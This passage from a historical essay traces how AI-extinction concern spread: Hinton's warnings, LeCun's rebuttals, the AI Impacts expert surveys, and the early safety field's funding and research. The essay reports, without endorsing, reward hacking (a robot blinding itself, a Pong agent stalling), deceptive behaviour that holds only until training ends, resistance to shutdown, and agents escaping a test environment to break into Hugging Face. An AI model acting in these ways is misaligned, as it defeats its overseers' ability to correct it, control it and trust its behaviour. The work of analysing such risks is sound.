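On May 25, 2023, Hinton gave a public lecture in Cambridge called "Two Paths to Intelligence." *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2023) lists the center, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the university's engineering department as organizers. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn had helped to found, gave Hinton a lecture hall and an audience, but the lecture is not evidence that the organized field had converted him. He had confided in Grosse three months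 earlier and had been giving interviews for more than three weeks.

His abstract for the lecture is mostly about hardware. It ends with the claim that digital computation may soon be much more intelligent than people, and it doesn't mention danger. *Digital versus biological intelligence*, the announcement from his hosts at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, promoted the event as a lecture on the risks of AI. In a later version of the abstract, Hinton added that people probably couldn't stop a superintelligence that wanted control. He had been saying this in interviews since early May, so the difference doesn't show that his hosts gave him the idea, but it suggests how he saw his contribution.

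### The statement on extinction

Five days after the Cambridge lecture, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its one-sentence statement, with Hinton and Bengio first on the list of signatories. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." More than 350 people signed it at first, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Sutskever, Russell and Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the skeptical AAAI panel 14 years earlier.

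The organized field produced the statement. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, ran the center, which had received money from Open Philanthropy. David Krueger, Bengio's former student, had proposed limiting the statement to a single sentence. A longer text would have forced the signatories to agree on causes and remedies. Hendrycks said many researchers had expressed such fears only in private, and he wanted to correct the impression that just a handful of people held them.

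Hinton had refused to sign the pause letter in March because he thought China wouldn't stop. The statement didn't ask for a pause, so he could sign it without changing his mind. Without it, he would still have given the same warning in newspapers, but it would have been easier to dismiss as one elderly scientist's opinion. The statement probably made more difference to researchers who already agreed with him but didn't want to speak out alone.

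Without the rationalists, Hinton would very likely have become concerned at about the same time, unless AI had developed more slowly. He would probably still have gone public in 2023, since he was famous, had no career left to protect, and had a newspaper willing to print his story.

### Why LeCun disagrees

Yann LeCun, a French-American computer scientist, worked under Hinton in Toronto in the 1980s and shared the Turing Award with him and Bengio. As chief AI scientist at Meta, he saw the same advances in language models as Hinton. He also knew the argument for catastrophic risk, having debated it with Russell and Bengio on Facebook in 2019. Russell repeated his argument that a robot told to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. LeCun replied that engineers would have to be extremely foolish to give a powerful machine a goal like that without safeguards.

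LeCun didn't think Hinton had learned anything new. In 2023 he wrote that Hinton had only started thinking about these things a couple of months earlier and that before then Hinton "didn't think machines were anywhere close to reaching human-level AI." The first claim is unfair, given what Hinton said in 2015, but the second matches Hinton's own account, so the two men agree on why Hinton changed his mind.

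LeCun has no doubt that superhuman AI will exist one day, but he thinks language models lack something essential. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and a cat can plan a route across the furniture to the top of a shelf. In his talks he compares the data that children and machines learn from. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with perhaps 2 million bytes a second reaching the brain from the eyes:

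16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

That is roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that text leaves out most of what a child learns about the physical world. Hinton looks at similar figures and is impressed by how much a network has learned with so few connections. When LeCun says a system has to act on the world to understand it, Hinton answers that this is "awfully tough on astrophysicists," who can't act on black holes.

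LeCun also argues that a language model's mistakes accumulate. If each word has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of *n* words stays on course is:

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of error on each word, its chance of writing 500 words without a mistake is less than 1%. But this calculation assumes that a model can't notice and correct its mistakes, and newer models often do. In December 2025 Hinton said that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months, according to Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns software engineering jobs could shrink sharply in 2026*. The evidence so far is mostly against LeCun's prediction that language models would stall, though he could still be right that they will never reach human level.

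LeCun also has an argument about control, which would matter even if he were wrong about timing. He told Rothman that the desire to dominate comes from testosterone and has nothing to do with intelligence. This is a good reply to people who fear a machine with a human lust for power, but Hinton's argument doesn't require the machine to have that desire. Rothman observed that ant colonies take food and kill competitors in vast numbers without wanting to dominate anything.

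LeCun's better reply is that engineers will decide what the machines pursue. He proposes "objective-driven AI," a system that predicts the consequences of its possible actions and takes only those that serve the goal people give it and respect built-in limits. In August 2025 Hinton suggested giving machines something like a mother's instinct to protect her child. LeCun responded that this was a simplified version of what he had recommended for years, and that the most important limits should include submission to humans and empathy. The two men want fairly similar machines, but LeCun thinks building them is ordinary engineering, to be improved by trial and error as aircraft were, while Hinton thinks nobody knows how to do it. Bengio sides with Hinton because, in his experience, AI systems find loopholes in almost any objective people write.

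LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to start his own company, which builds systems that learn how the physical world works, and in 2026 he still denied that language models would lead to human-level intelligence. That weakens the claim, which critics sometimes make, that his views come from Meta's commercial interests. But he still has a financial interest in the question, because his new company depends on his being right.

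LeCun's case shows that seeing powerful AI systems isn't enough to make a researcher worry. He and Hinton looked at the same systems, but only Hinton concluded that the systems understood what they were saying, so in that sense LeCun never had a capability shock. Hinton told the *New Statesman* that this is what he and LeCun fundamentally disagree about.

The Canadian computer scientist Richard Sutton is a better test case because he did expect very capable machines soon. In 2015 he gave a 25% chance that human-level AI would arrive by 2030, far earlier than Hinton expected. But in a 2023 talk he argued that people should plan for AI to succeed them and shouldn't fear or resist it. To recognize a catastrophic risk, a researcher who expects superhuman AI also has to believe that it would be hard to control and that losing control would be bad. Hinton held both beliefs by 2015, after the rationalists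 and Bostrom had spent many years spreading them, though he may well have reached them himself.

### Hinton's position in 2026

Hinton has continued to warn about AI and has become more willing to ask governments to stop it. In October 2023 he told students in Toronto to work on AI safety and to follow the example of Sutskever, Grosse and their colleague David Duvenaud, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* (2023). That month he, Bengio and 22 other experts asked companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. When he won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, he said he hoped the prize would make people take his fears more seriously. In 2023 he had dismissed even a six-month pause as unrealistic, but in September 2026 he called on governments to forbid companies from building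 extremely powerful AI, according to CNews' *«Крестный отец ИИ» призвал запретить сверхмощные нейросети* (2026).

Hinton's estimates of the danger have varied. In 2023 he gave *The Spectator* a figure of 50%, saying that people should give that number when they understand very little. In December 2024 he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%, and a year later he gave the same range for AI taking over the world. These numbers are probably best read as rough expressions of worry. He doesn't consider himself a doomer and still thinks AI could do enormous good, but he told the *Guardian* in November 2026 that humanity might have been better off without it.

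In that interview, which 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) summarizes, Hinton compared that summer's AI incidents to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In the best-known incident, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hinton expected an AI equivalent of Chernobyl that year or the next, perhaps a worldwide power failure or a week without electronic payments, and thought it might finally make world leaders act.

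He also has a proposal that grew out of his old comparison with parents and children. In 2015 he mentioned a mother and baby as the exception to his rule, because biology makes the mother respond to the baby. He now wants developers to build a similar response into AI, so that it will care about people even after it can rewrite itself. Otherwise, he says, humanity is "toast." International Business Times UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) points out that no one has shown how to do this.

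Hinton now takes some of his views on timing from the organized field. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots with human feedback, co-wrote a paper with Yudkowsky in 2013 and later founded an alignment research center. In November 2026 he spoke at a lecture series that Hinton hosts in Toronto. Christiano said that if the laboratories built as fast as they could and nobody intervened, an AI takeover would be something like a coin toss. Hinton had been thinking in terms of ten years and found it terrifying to hear that a takeover might happen within 18 months, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026). He said he would pass the warning to a group of government leaders that Friday, the day he joined the European Union's heads of government in Dublin to discuss AI safety.

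## What surveys show about ordinary AI researchers

Bengio and Hinton are famous enough that reporters ask for their views, but most of the tens of thousands of other people who publish at the main machine learning conferences have never said anything in public about extinction. Surveys are the best evidence of what they believe, though finding out where those beliefs came from is much harder.

The first well-known survey included few ordinary AI researchers. In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked several groups when machines would match human ability and what would happen next. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, they reported that respondents saw a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity. But only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological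 Unemployment* (2017). The largest group, 72 people who had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, also had the highest response rate.

Oren Etzioni, the critic who had spoken of a "Frankenstein complex," ran a small survey in 2016. He asked fellows of the AAAI when superintelligence would arrive, and more than 90% of those who replied said it would take more than 25 years or never happen. He concluded that the experts didn't consider it a threat. But he had asked only about timing, and someone who expects superintelligence in 40 years may still consider it dangerous.

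### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a small research group whose lead researcher, Katja Grace, has run the survey four times. She and her colleagues invite every author they can find from leading conferences and journals, rather than choosing experts themselves. They used two conferences in 2016 and 2022 and have used six venues since then. They ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, they invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 replies and analyzed 1,580 of them after excluding those from people invited by mistake.

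| Survey | Respondents (response rate) | Year by which high-level machine intelligence is as likely as not | Median chance of disaster | Want more safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 5% | 48% |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2059 | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 5% | 70% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 (10%) | 2042 | 10% | 72% |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines high-level machine intelligence as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

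Grace and her colleagues asked about the chance of disaster in two ways. In 2016 and in later surveys, they asked researchers to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of such machines, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)." *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports median answers of 10% for extremely good, 25% for good, 20% for neutral, 15% for bad and 5% for extremely bad.

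From 2022 they also asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, gives three versions of this question, and each respondent saw only one of them:

- how likely future AI advances are to cause such a disaster
- how likely people's inability to control advanced AI is to cause it
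- how likely AI advances are to cause it within the next 100 years

The table uses the "extremely bad" outcome for 2016 and the first of these three versions for the later surveys.

### Before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts ran its first two surveys before ChatGPT appeared and the other two after it. Researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved only two years earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 12 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The systems that surprised Bengio seem to have surprised ordinary researchers too, since their forecasts changed much as one would expect after a sudden advance in capabilities.

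AI researchers' estimates of the danger hardly moved at first. The median chance they gave to disaster was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. On the older question about long-run effects, the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. That may be because AI Impacts had added four venues, so the two surveys sampled somewhat different kinds of researchers. But there is no sign that the field as a whole reacted as Bengio did.

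By December 2024 the median had doubled to 10%, but this may reflect only a small change in opinion. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so many say 5% or 10% and few say 7%. If 51 people out of 100 say 10% or more and the rest say 5% or less, the median is 10%, but it falls to 5% if two of the 51 change their answer to 5%. In the fourth survey 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so a similarly small shift could have lowered the median. The average rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

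Researchers also disagreed widely about the chance of disaster. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of researchers in the fourth survey put it at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

Support for safety research rose by 21 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and by only 3 points afterward. During the earlier period, Russell published his book, Open Philanthropy paid for safety research at universities, and the big AI companies hired safety teams. The early rise is the best sign in these surveys that arguments and institutions influenced ordinary researchers before the technology shocked them. But AI Impacts defined safety research broadly, including work on public policy and on making systems easier to interpret. Studies of biased algorithms in the same years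 gave researchers reasons unrelated to extinction to want such work, and language models were already improving quickly.

### Can the surveys be trusted?

AI Impacts has close ties to the rationalists. Grace wrote a report for MIRI in 2013, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, cites it. When the results of the 2023 survey came out, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the survey might be biased toward alarm. People who already worry about AI might be more willing to spend 15 minutes answering questions about it.

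Grace answers the concern about selection bias at length in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress," and she and her colleagues paid people to take part so that they wouldn't hear only from enthusiasts. In 2022 she tried invitations with the logos of Oxford, MIRI, Bostrom's institute and AI Impacts, and one with no logo. Response rates were similar, though she admits that this wasn't a careful experiment. About 95% of the people who answered any questions in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

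Her best evidence comes from people who had barely thought about the subject. In the 2023 survey, respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of disaster, the same as for all respondents. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest, so committed safety researchers can't have produced the result.

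People with an unusual interest in AI risk can answer very differently from the AI Impacts respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organizers of a Harvard event on extinction risk from AI asked the audience nearly the same question beforehand, the median answer was between 40% and 60%.

Still, nine out of ten people invited to the fourth survey didn't reply. The roughly 760 respondents who gave a disaster at least a 10% chance make up nearly 4% of everyone invited, so that is the minimum share. The true share is probably far higher, but the claim that a typical researcher gives a disaster a 10% chance depends on respondents resembling the people who didn't reply.

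A harder problem is that researchers' estimates varied with the wording of the question. In both 2022 and 2023, the median was 5% when Grace and her colleagues asked about future AI advances in general, but 10% when they asked about people's inability to control AI. The second figure should not be higher, because losing control is only one way AI could cause a disaster. Different people answered the two versions, and rounding may exaggerate the gap. But mentioning a specific way for things to go wrong may also make a disaster easier to imagine. If so, the people who spread the argument for misalignment could have raised researchers' estimates just by describing how a disaster might happen.

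Other choices of wording matter even more. When the question in the fourth survey was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the median date moved from 2042 to 2098. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers by the AI researcher Baobao Zhang and her colleagues, reported a median of only 2% for the chance of an extremely bad outcome, using a similar but not identical question. Grace also discusses a 2023 experiment in which Ezra Karger and his colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in" some number. Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than usual.

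Grace doubts that this experiment undermines her results. Someone who meant 0.0001% would be more likely to round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject also give numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who haven't, and if 5% were a mistake, more thought should correct it. This seems right, but it supports the view that researchers see a real risk, not any particular number. Grace herself says that their forecasts are unreliable and that the survey is valuable because it disproves the idea that nobody in AI is worried.

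### What researchers do with a 5% risk

A researcher can say in a survey that AI has a 5% chance of ending civilization and then go back to training models. Hinton, for example, would have given a gloomy answer if AI Impacts had asked him in 2015, but he ignored the danger for another seven years. The surveys are therefore a good measure of whether researchers have noticed the risk, but a much worse measure of how concerned they are, and they provide almost no evidence of what researchers do about it.

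The first survey came closest to separating these. Grace and her colleagues summarized Russell's argument about misalignment and asked respondents what they thought of it. About 70% thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63% said that working on the problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. In 2016, then, most respondents accepted the argument, but most also thought the problem could wait, which was roughly Bengio's position three years later.

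Later answers are similar. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good long-run outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of this group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Portfolio reports that 72% of respondents to the fourth survey wanted more safety research, while 34% wanted AI to progress faster and 34% wanted it to progress slower. The share who wanted it much slower was 9%, up from 5%. Researchers can support safety research without changing their own work, so it isn't surprising that more of them support it than support a slowdown.

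Researchers also worry more about other dangers. In the fourth survey, respondents judged which possible developments over the next 30 years deserved substantial or extreme concern. False information such as deepfakes came first, at 83%, followed by large-scale manipulation of public opinion, at 77%. Only 46% felt that way about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals, the danger that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had written about.

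Few AI researchers bring up extinction unprompted. In a larger survey, Cian O'Donovan and his colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to describe their concerns in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes researchers' concerns as "far more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded" than talk of extinction suggests. O'Donovan's survey also has problems, since only 4% of the people invited replied and the team sorted the answers by hand. The two results are compatible, because a person can consider a disaster possible without it being the first thing that comes to mind.

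This makes the 5% answers from people who had barely thought about AI risk weaker evidence about the counterfactual than they seem. They may show that researchers can notice the risk without much help from the rationalists, but Grace's questions mentioned extinction before people gave a number, and by 2023 newspapers were covering the risk.

### Had they heard the argument?

In early 2022, Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had published at the two largest machine learning conferences. About three quarters had heard of AI safety in some form. Only about four in ten had heard of AI alignment, the usual name for the problem, though more than 20 years had passed since Yudkowsky founded his institute and seven since the open letter from San Juan.

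Gates then presented the arguments that advanced AI would be misaligned and would resist shutdown. The researchers were divided over both. Some expected engineers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work, catch it in testing, or avoid giving a machine a dangerous objective, much as LeCun has argued. About a fifth thought general-purpose AI would never exist.

Gates contacted them again five or six months later. About half said that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and about 15% said that it had led them to do something new at work. People may exaggerate such effects to please an interviewer, and some may have meant only that they had read an article. Even so, one conversation seems to have influenced many researchers. This supports Critch's view that people readily follow the argument once somebody explains it, but it also shows that many researchers had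 not yet heard it in detail.

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were divided too. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) reported a survey of the field from May and June 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released. Respondents split almost evenly on whether artificial general intelligence was an important concern, but 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Someone could agree with that statement because they worried about an AI system giving a false missile warning, rather than about one resisting its operators, so the result doesn't show that a third of the field accepted the argument about misalignment.

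Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how others would answer, and some guesses were far off. For example, researchers greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that larger models could solve real-world problems. These errors make Hendrycks's claim that many researchers voiced their fears only in private more plausible.

In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field tested their knowledge of safety more directly. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the people least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence," the usual name for Omohundro and Bostrom's argument about machines that seek power and survival. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 57% of the sample must therefore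 have agreed without knowing the term:

78% − 21% = 57%

Some of them may have known the idea under another name. But anyone who studied this part of the literature closely would have met the term almost at once, so most of them can't have become concerned that way.

The link between knowledge and concern could exist because learning about instrumental convergence worries people, or because worried people read more about safety. Gates's follow-up interviews suggest that the first effect is real, but some people, such as LeCun, know the argument well and reject it. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Field found that experts see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they can't. A researcher who sees AI as a tool might know the safety literature well and still think it describes a different kind of machine.

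### Recognition in 2026

More recent surveys show more alarm, but they are hard to compare with the AI Impacts series. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in early October 2026, after a summer of incidents with escaped AI agents. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which probably describes the same survey, reports that more than half would slow or stop it. 9.7% expected AI to have an extremely negative effect on humanity in the long run, and nearly half expected a good effect.

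*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a larger study from late 2025, in which 272 experts from various fields assessed 24 risks. The study is mostly about events far smaller than extinction, because a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

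None of these surveys is a good guide to opinion inside the leading AI companies. Portfolio notes that company researchers are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts sample because their employers publish less and less at the conferences it draws on. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research released interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and said he would leave if he didn't think his work was reducing the danger. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers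 to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

The July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" is better evidence that concern had spread beyond a few safety specialists. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed it when it came out. Signing a public letter about your employer's business takes more commitment than telling an anonymous survey that you would like more safety research, so signing was a modest form of action. But it is hard to infer from the number of signatures what share of employees agreed. The signatories were also not a sample of people who had reached their views independently, because their companies employ safety researchers from the organized field, and anyone who worked there in 2026 had probably heard the argument many times.

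In September, Hinton, Bengio, scientists at AI companies and others put their names to a joint paper on the risk. By then even the oldest version of the worry, an intelligence explosion, had become a normal research topic. In 2009, the AAAI panel had wanted to reassure the public about it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Good's 1960s paper on the subject alongside a September 2026 working paper, "What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?" One of its two publishers was the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began as part of Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

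## How many years the organized field gained

Researchers who became alarmed in 2023 could build on an existing field. In 2014 the mathematician Haggstrom estimated that the number of people working seriously on how to control a superintelligence was barely in double digits. In 2022 the careers charity 80,000 Hours guessed that about 400 people worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI. The two counts use different definitions, but together they suggest that the field doubled about every 18 months. The rationalists helped start the field, so this head start is probably their most measurable contribution. Its value depends on how much of the work would have happened without them, and on whether they also brought dangerous AI closer.

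### Who paid for the early work

The grants that Elon Musk funded after the San Juan meeting were the first for AI safety work explicitly aimed at mainstream academics, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Roughly 300 applications arrived within three months of the announcement. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Francesca Rossi, then president of IJCAI, among the winners. Dietterich's project studied how a learning system could detect when it was failing to handle something new.

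Most of the grants were small, with the average team getting roughly $190,000 over as long as three years. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) gives the largest as $1.5 million. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, it went to a planned center on AI policy at Oxford and Cambridge, which Bostrom said would study AI systems that "exceed human capabilities in most domains of interest." AI Impacts received $49,310. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) wrote that this and a smaller grant from Bostrom's institute would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. She ran her first survey of AI researchers during that time.

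Musk said he gave the money because so many leading AI researchers had signed the 2015 open letter. But the people who handled it came largely from the organized field. Daniel Dewey of Bostrom's institute helped run the competition. Open Philanthropy, then part of GiveWell, added $1,186,000 to fund more of the good proposals. GiveWell disclosed that one of its analysts had run MIRI, that MIRI's new head shared a house with two other analysts, and that MIRI had submitted two of the proposals. One MIRI project won a grant.

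GiveWell thought it fairly likely that some of the academics' projects would have found money elsewhere, but doubted that most would. The number of applications suggests that hundreds of researchers were willing to work on safety if somebody paid them, though some surely relabeled what they were already doing. Although a rich donor with no links to the rationalists could have started much the same program, none had.

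Open Philanthropy soon became the field's largest funder. It gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million to a new policy center at Georgetown University in 2019. The rationalists' influence on it is unusually easy to trace. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who later ran it, published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong, explaining why he wouldn't recommend it to donors. By 2016, before any startling chatbot had appeared, he had publicly changed his mind about the importance of AI risk after years of argument with rationalists and effective altruists. Without the community, it is hard to see why a foundation that grew out of a charity for comparing health programs would have spent so much on AI before 2020.

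### Turning the worry into machine learning

Money was of limited use while machine learning researchers had no clear idea of what to work on. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave them a list. The six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they illustrated five research problems with a robot that cleans offices:

- **Side effects:** The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
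- **Reward hacking:** Its makers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** It should treat a stray phone differently from a candy wrapper, but it can't ask people about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** It should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** Habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

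Some of these are harder than they look. To prevent side effects, engineers might penalize the robot for any change in the office since it started. But then the robot would also try to stop other people from changing anything. The engineers could instead compare the office with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway across a room carrying a heavy box.

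Amodei and colleagues distanced themselves from Bostrom. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents, and that invoking them could lead to needless speculation. They listed his institute and Yudkowsky's under the heading "Futurist Community." This made the subject safer for graduate students to take up, much as Russell's letter had made it safer for professors.

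"Concrete Problems in AI Safety," by Dario Amodei and five colleagues, still drew a good deal on the futurists' work. Machine learning researchers had already written a lot about safe exploration and distributional shift, problems that arise in ordinary products, but much less about side effects and reward hacking, where the designer has stated the wrong objective. On side effects, the paper cites a 2012 piece by Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute, who had asked LessWrong readers to help with the mathematics. It describes reward hacking as a generalization of "wireheading," in which a machine tampers with its own reward, and MIRI had studied wireheading. Christiano, one of the six, was funded by a grant from the 2015 program.

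*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) also cites a 1994 paper in which two computer scientists called on their colleagues to formalize Asimov's law that a robot may not harm a human. One of the two was Oren Etzioni, who later became one of Bostrom's best-known critics. Few people took this up, which shows how little can come of a good idea with no field behind it. The 2016 list was taken up much more widely. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) described it as commonly cited, but argued that such frameworks miss some of what goes wrong when people use real systems.

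### Learning from human preferences

A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues, mostly from OpenAI and DeepMind, worked on scalable oversight in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They started from the fact that people can often recognize good behavior, such as a robot doing a backflip, even when they can't demonstrate it or write a formula for it.

In their method, the program tries things out and a person watches pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices:

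P(person prefers clip 1) = e^(r₁) ÷ (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards the model assigns to the two clips. If they are 2 and 1, the model predicts that the person will prefer clip 1 about 73% of the time. Whenever she prefers clip 2, training adjusts the model to narrow or reverse the gap. Meanwhile, the program learns to earn as much predicted reward as it can, and its new attempts supply new clips.

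Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. On a set of simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as giving the program the true score, though the method had more trouble with Atari games. The researchers also saw some reward hacking. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a program playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

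"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" cites Bostrom and Russell on misalignment in its introduction, so the motive for the work came partly from the organized field. The technique mostly came from elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues write that they follow "the same basic approach" that Riad Akrour and his colleagues published in 2012 and 2014, and they list about ten other groups that had trained machines on human ratings or rankings. Christiano's group made the approach work with large neural networks. Somebody else would probably have done this once companies had language models that produced rambling text and didn't follow instructions, though perhaps a few years later.

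### Safety teams inside the companies

DeepMind and OpenAI had safety researchers well before either had a product that worried the public. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote the 2017 paper, joined online discussions with Yudkowsky in the early 2000s. In 2011 he told a LessWrong interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century. Dario Amodei advised Open Philanthropy on the 2015 grants, led the work on the 2016 list, and then joined OpenAI. In 2021 he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic, and Jaan Tallinn led its $124 million first funding round.

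These teams probably depended on the organized field more than the papers did. A company without a founder like Legg would have hired people to stop its chatbot from insulting customers, and some of those people would have become interested in stranger failures. But it would have been much less likely to hire them in 2016, before it had a chatbot or customers.

### What proved useful

OpenAI used a version of the 2017 method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train ChatGPT, and its competitors adopted similar methods. Judged by adoption, RLHF is the most successful product of safety research so far, but wide use doesn't show that it made AI safer. It works only as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one, which becomes harder as the systems become more capable than the people judging them. Christiano (2023) still defends the work in *Thoughts on the Impact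 of RLHF Research*, but he warns against assuming that progress on the technique is progress on alignment.

The head start also meant some people were ready to test new systems. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a small team at the research center Christiano founded in 2021 tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself to other computers, and found that it mostly couldn't. A government that first took an interest in March 2023 would have needed months just to decide what such a test should measure.

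Developers have made much less use of MIRI's mathematics. One of the main problems MIRI studied was how a machine that designs a more capable successor could establish that anything the successor proves to be safe really is safe. If the successor reasons by the same rules, the machine must first establish that whatever those rules prove is true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this difficult. It shows that if a logical system can prove the statement "if X is provable in this system, then X is true," it can already prove X. A system that could prove that statement for every X could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in 2013, and MIRI spent years looking for ways around it.

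The problem is real for a machine that acts only on proofs. Today's systems are neural networks that nobody can prove much about, so their makers seldom run into it. Amodei and colleagues observed in 2016 that MIRI's work was more philosophical than theirs and hadn't focused much on modern machine learning. At the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders announced that the main, mostly secret line of research they had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

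Some of MIRI's concepts stayed in use longer than its proofs. Developers still use the word "corrigible," from a 2015 paper by MIRI researchers and Armstrong, for a system that lets people correct it or shut it down. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and several co-authors, some with ties to MIRI, argued that training might produce a system that had its own goal and behaved well only until training ended. This restates Bostrom's treacherous turn for neural networks. Hubinger later ran experiments on such deception at Anthropic.

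### A formula for preparation time

How many years did all this gain? Let *D* be the date when dangerous systems arrive and *S* the date when serious work on controlling them starts. The time available for preparation is *D* − *S*. Let *D*′ and *S*′ be the same dates in a world without the community. The gain is then

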